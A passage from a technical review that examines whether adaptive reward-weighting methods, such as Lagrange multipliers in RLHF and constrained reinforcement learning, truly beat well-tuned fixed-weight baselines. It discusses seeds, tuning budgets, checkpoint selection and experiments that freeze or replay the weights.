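| He and colleagues, tool calling with the 1.5B model | 1.47 points (rewards summed) | 0.20 points (normalised separately) |

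The figures for Pang and colleagues are averages over three models. Adding a second fixed coefficient cut the multiplier's average lead by more than half. In the rows for Lu and He, the weights stay the same and something else about training changes, so a baseline can sometimes get stronger without better weights.

Random variation can produce some of this pattern. Even if two baselines were equally good, chance would separate their scores by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the table puts the better one in the last column. The drop in He and colleagues' row could be mostly chance. The drop in *When Rewards Disagree* is harder to attribute to chance because each figure averages three seeds. The adaptive method in that paper still kept an advantage in length, with answers about 20% shorter than the stronger baseline's.

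These rows cover only two fixed weights, so we can't tell whether a full search would remove the remaining lead.

### Weak weights and mismatched trade-offs

Equal weights, the only fixed weighting that He and colleagues used, are easy to justify but seldom the best choice. A wider grid can also miss the best weights if its values are too far apart. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, the weights that Dai and colleagues tried jump from 2 to 5.

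Equal weights can also hide a difference in scale. If the scores in He and colleagues' tool-calling task vary in proportion to their ranges, equal weights give correctness six times as much influence as format within a group. An adaptive rule based on the scores' spread can correct this imbalance, but so can a constant weight of 6 on format. Researchers could test whether the rule needs to keep adapting by comparing it with a baseline that divides each reward by its standard deviation, measured before training and then held fixed.

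A model can look better than another when it is only at a different point on the same trade-off frontier. In Girgis and colleagues' maths results, for example, the largest gap came with answers twice as long. When the frontier is unknown, mixing two models can roughly correct for this.

Kancheti and colleagues reported results that allow such a correction, because they also trained a model with a multiplier on consistency alone.

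| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on consistency only | 66.16% | 0.54% |
| Constant weights on all three rewards | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| Multipliers on all three rewards | 67.16% | 1.73% |

Suppose an operator sends 52% of questions, chosen at random, to the first model and 48% to the last. The mixture's contradiction rate is 1.11%, the same as the constant-weight model's, and its expected accuracy is 66.64%. At this matched rate, the adaptive models' accuracy lead over constant weights is 0.32 points instead of 0.84. The remaining lead could easily be noise, and it comes from comparing two adaptive runs with one fixed run.

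### Changes that come with the adaptive rule

Researchers often introduce an adaptive rule together with other improvements. For example, Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, and Moskovitz and colleagues' best methods also changed the objective. A comparison can isolate the effect of the weights only if the fixed baseline includes the same changes.

Raising one weight while the others stay the same changes the balance of the training signal and, less visibly, raises the effective learning rate by increasing the total signal. In Pang and colleagues' method, for example, if two-thirds of the training questions have human ratings, a multiplier of 1 makes the advantages 1.9 times as large on a question that 60% of people got wrong.

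Common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This cancels a constant scale factor but only partly cancels one that changes during the run. It also doesn't restore the balance between the rewards and a separate KL penalty or supervised loss. The comparison in *Safe RLHF* may have this problem, as explained earlier.

Making the weights sum to one in both methods would remove part of the difference. Another option is to tune the learning rate separately for each method. Lu and colleagues' GRPO results suggest that such settings deserve at least as much attention as the weights.

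### Tuning budgets, seeds and selection

Trying more settings tends to improve the best result even if all the settings are equally good. In that case, if each setting gets one training run and results follow a normal distribution, the best result will exceed the true mean by the following amounts on average.

| Settings tried | Expected excess of the best result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
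| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 1.97 |

If researchers try four versions of an adaptive rule and one fixed weighting, the best adaptive run will look about one standard deviation better through luck alone. Lu and Jiang's best COVER result, which came from one of four targets, could partly reflect this luck. Averaging three seeds per target reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

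The same effect can also inflate a fixed baseline's score. After a sweep of 25 weights with one run each, the best score could be almost two standard deviations too high. Researchers should therefore retrain the chosen weight with new seeds before any comparison. Spoor and colleagues trained separate agents at their chosen multiplier, and those runs revealed the missed cost limits.

Choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another also helps. Pang and colleagues chose the multiplier's risk budget on validation data. Accuracy on elusive questions was 1.7 points lower on the test set than on the validation set for one model, and 3.7 and 1.4 points higher for the other two, so there is no sign that the chosen budget suited only the validation questions. However, they compared several budgets for the multiplier, while their main table gives two "representative" fixed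 coefficients.

Separate test data cannot correct for too few seeds. Rajput and Vogelstein's two runs with a budget of 0.5 questions differed by 3.6 points in accuracy. If that gap is typical, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 points, and researchers would need about 50 runs per method for a true gain of 1 point to equal two standard errors. That estimate is very rough because it comes from only two runs, but even a standard deviation of 1 point would require eight runs per method.

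Selecting checkpoints by the reported score can also inflate a result. An oscillating run passes through many trade-offs, so its best checkpoint may look good even if a developer would have had no reason to stop there. In the first version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues compared the peak performance of the plain and PID-controlled multipliers, reasoning that developers can deploy the best model found during training. That comparison is fair if a separate evaluation selects the checkpoint. Lu and colleagues averaged the checkpoints on each method's trade-off frontier, which could favour a rule whose runs vary more if the same scores were used to choose the frontier and compute the average.

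### Freezing and replaying the weights

Two extra experiments could separate most of these explanations. The first freezes the reward weights from an adaptive run and trains again from the start. The second is the replay described earlier, in which a new run with a different seed follows the recorded weights step by step.

The choice of frozen value matters because a multiplier may spend half the run rising to the right value or may still be oscillating when training stops. The table shows both cases for the earlier two-response example, where a weight of about 2.4 gives the required average cost of 0.20.

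| Path of the multiplier | Cost if frozen at the final value | Cost if frozen at the run's average |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 2.4 in the first half, then stays there | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Swings evenly around 2.4 and stops at a peak of 3.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Averaging the weight over the last part of the run, using whole cycles if it oscillates, would give 2.4 in both cases. If the weight is still drifting at the end, researchers could try both its final value and its average.

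The results of the two experiments, compared with new adaptive runs, would have fairly clear meanings:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights do as well as the adaptive rule | The rule found a better constant |
| Replayed weights do as well, but frozen weights do worse | The order of the weights mattered, but feedback didn't |
| The adaptive rule does better than both | Feedback corrected for differences between runs |

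A further run could replay the same weights in reverse order. Their average and range would stay the same, so the run would show whether the gain came from starting low and ending high.

Kancheti and colleagues ran something close to the first experiment, but they held the weights at the multipliers' starting values, not their final ones. Huang and colleagues' results with precomputed multipliers suggest that a frozen multiplier can work when a model stays close to its reference model, though their study had no adaptive run for comparison.

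Both experiments still need to compare the methods at a matched operating point, or to plot the full frontier using several fixed weights and several multiplier thresholds. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two cost limits per task, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. In their robot results, the looser limits reversed the ranking of the methods, so testing a single limit could have supported either conclusion.

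### Gains that tuning may not remove

Some leads hardly shrink when the baseline improves. In the second stage of Girgis and colleagues' driving test, the multipliers led equal weights by 0.146 and the informed weights by 0.131. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Pang and colleagues' multiplier beat the better fixed coefficient by 4.1 points on elusive questions, and raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 1 made the baseline worse. A finer search might still find better fixed weights, but these results don't suggest that just any small change to the weights would close the gap.

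Adaptive weights may also have an advantage in longer training, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' extended runs. A developer could retune the fixed weights for the longer run, but only if they know its length in advance.

Kwon and colleagues adjusted their multiplier during deployment and tested it under a broader change in conditions. For comparison, they ran a small sweep of fixed values on training tasks and chose the one with the fewest budget violations among those that didn't clearly reduce reward. They then tested both multipliers on unseen tasks, drawing a new cost budget for each deployment. The fixed multiplier had to suit all of these tasks and budgets, although the policy also received the remaining budget as an input. The adaptive multiplier still had a lower average cost in four of the five environments.

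Their results also depend on how one measures safety. For the simulated four-legged robot, using the adaptive multiplier instead of none reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but raised the average excess over the budget, counting episodes within it as zero, from 1.56 to 2.23. Reporting only one of these measures would be misleading.

Different situations can also need different weights at the same time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single penalty makes an agent too cautious in safe states and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. As with limits on single prompts, this objection applies to a single adaptive multiplier as much as to a fixed weight.

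Changing data is probably the clearest reason to keep adjusting a weight. Suppose new training prompts gradually replace the old ones in the two-response example, so that the costly response is worth 3 more than the safe one instead of 1. At the old weight of 2.386, the average cost rises from 0.20 to 0.65. Returning it to 0.20 requires a weight of 4.386, which a multiplier could find without anyone noticing that the prompts had changed. A developer using fixed weights would have to detect the rise and tune again. Most of the language model experiments described here used a fixed set of training prompts, so they did little to test this advantage.
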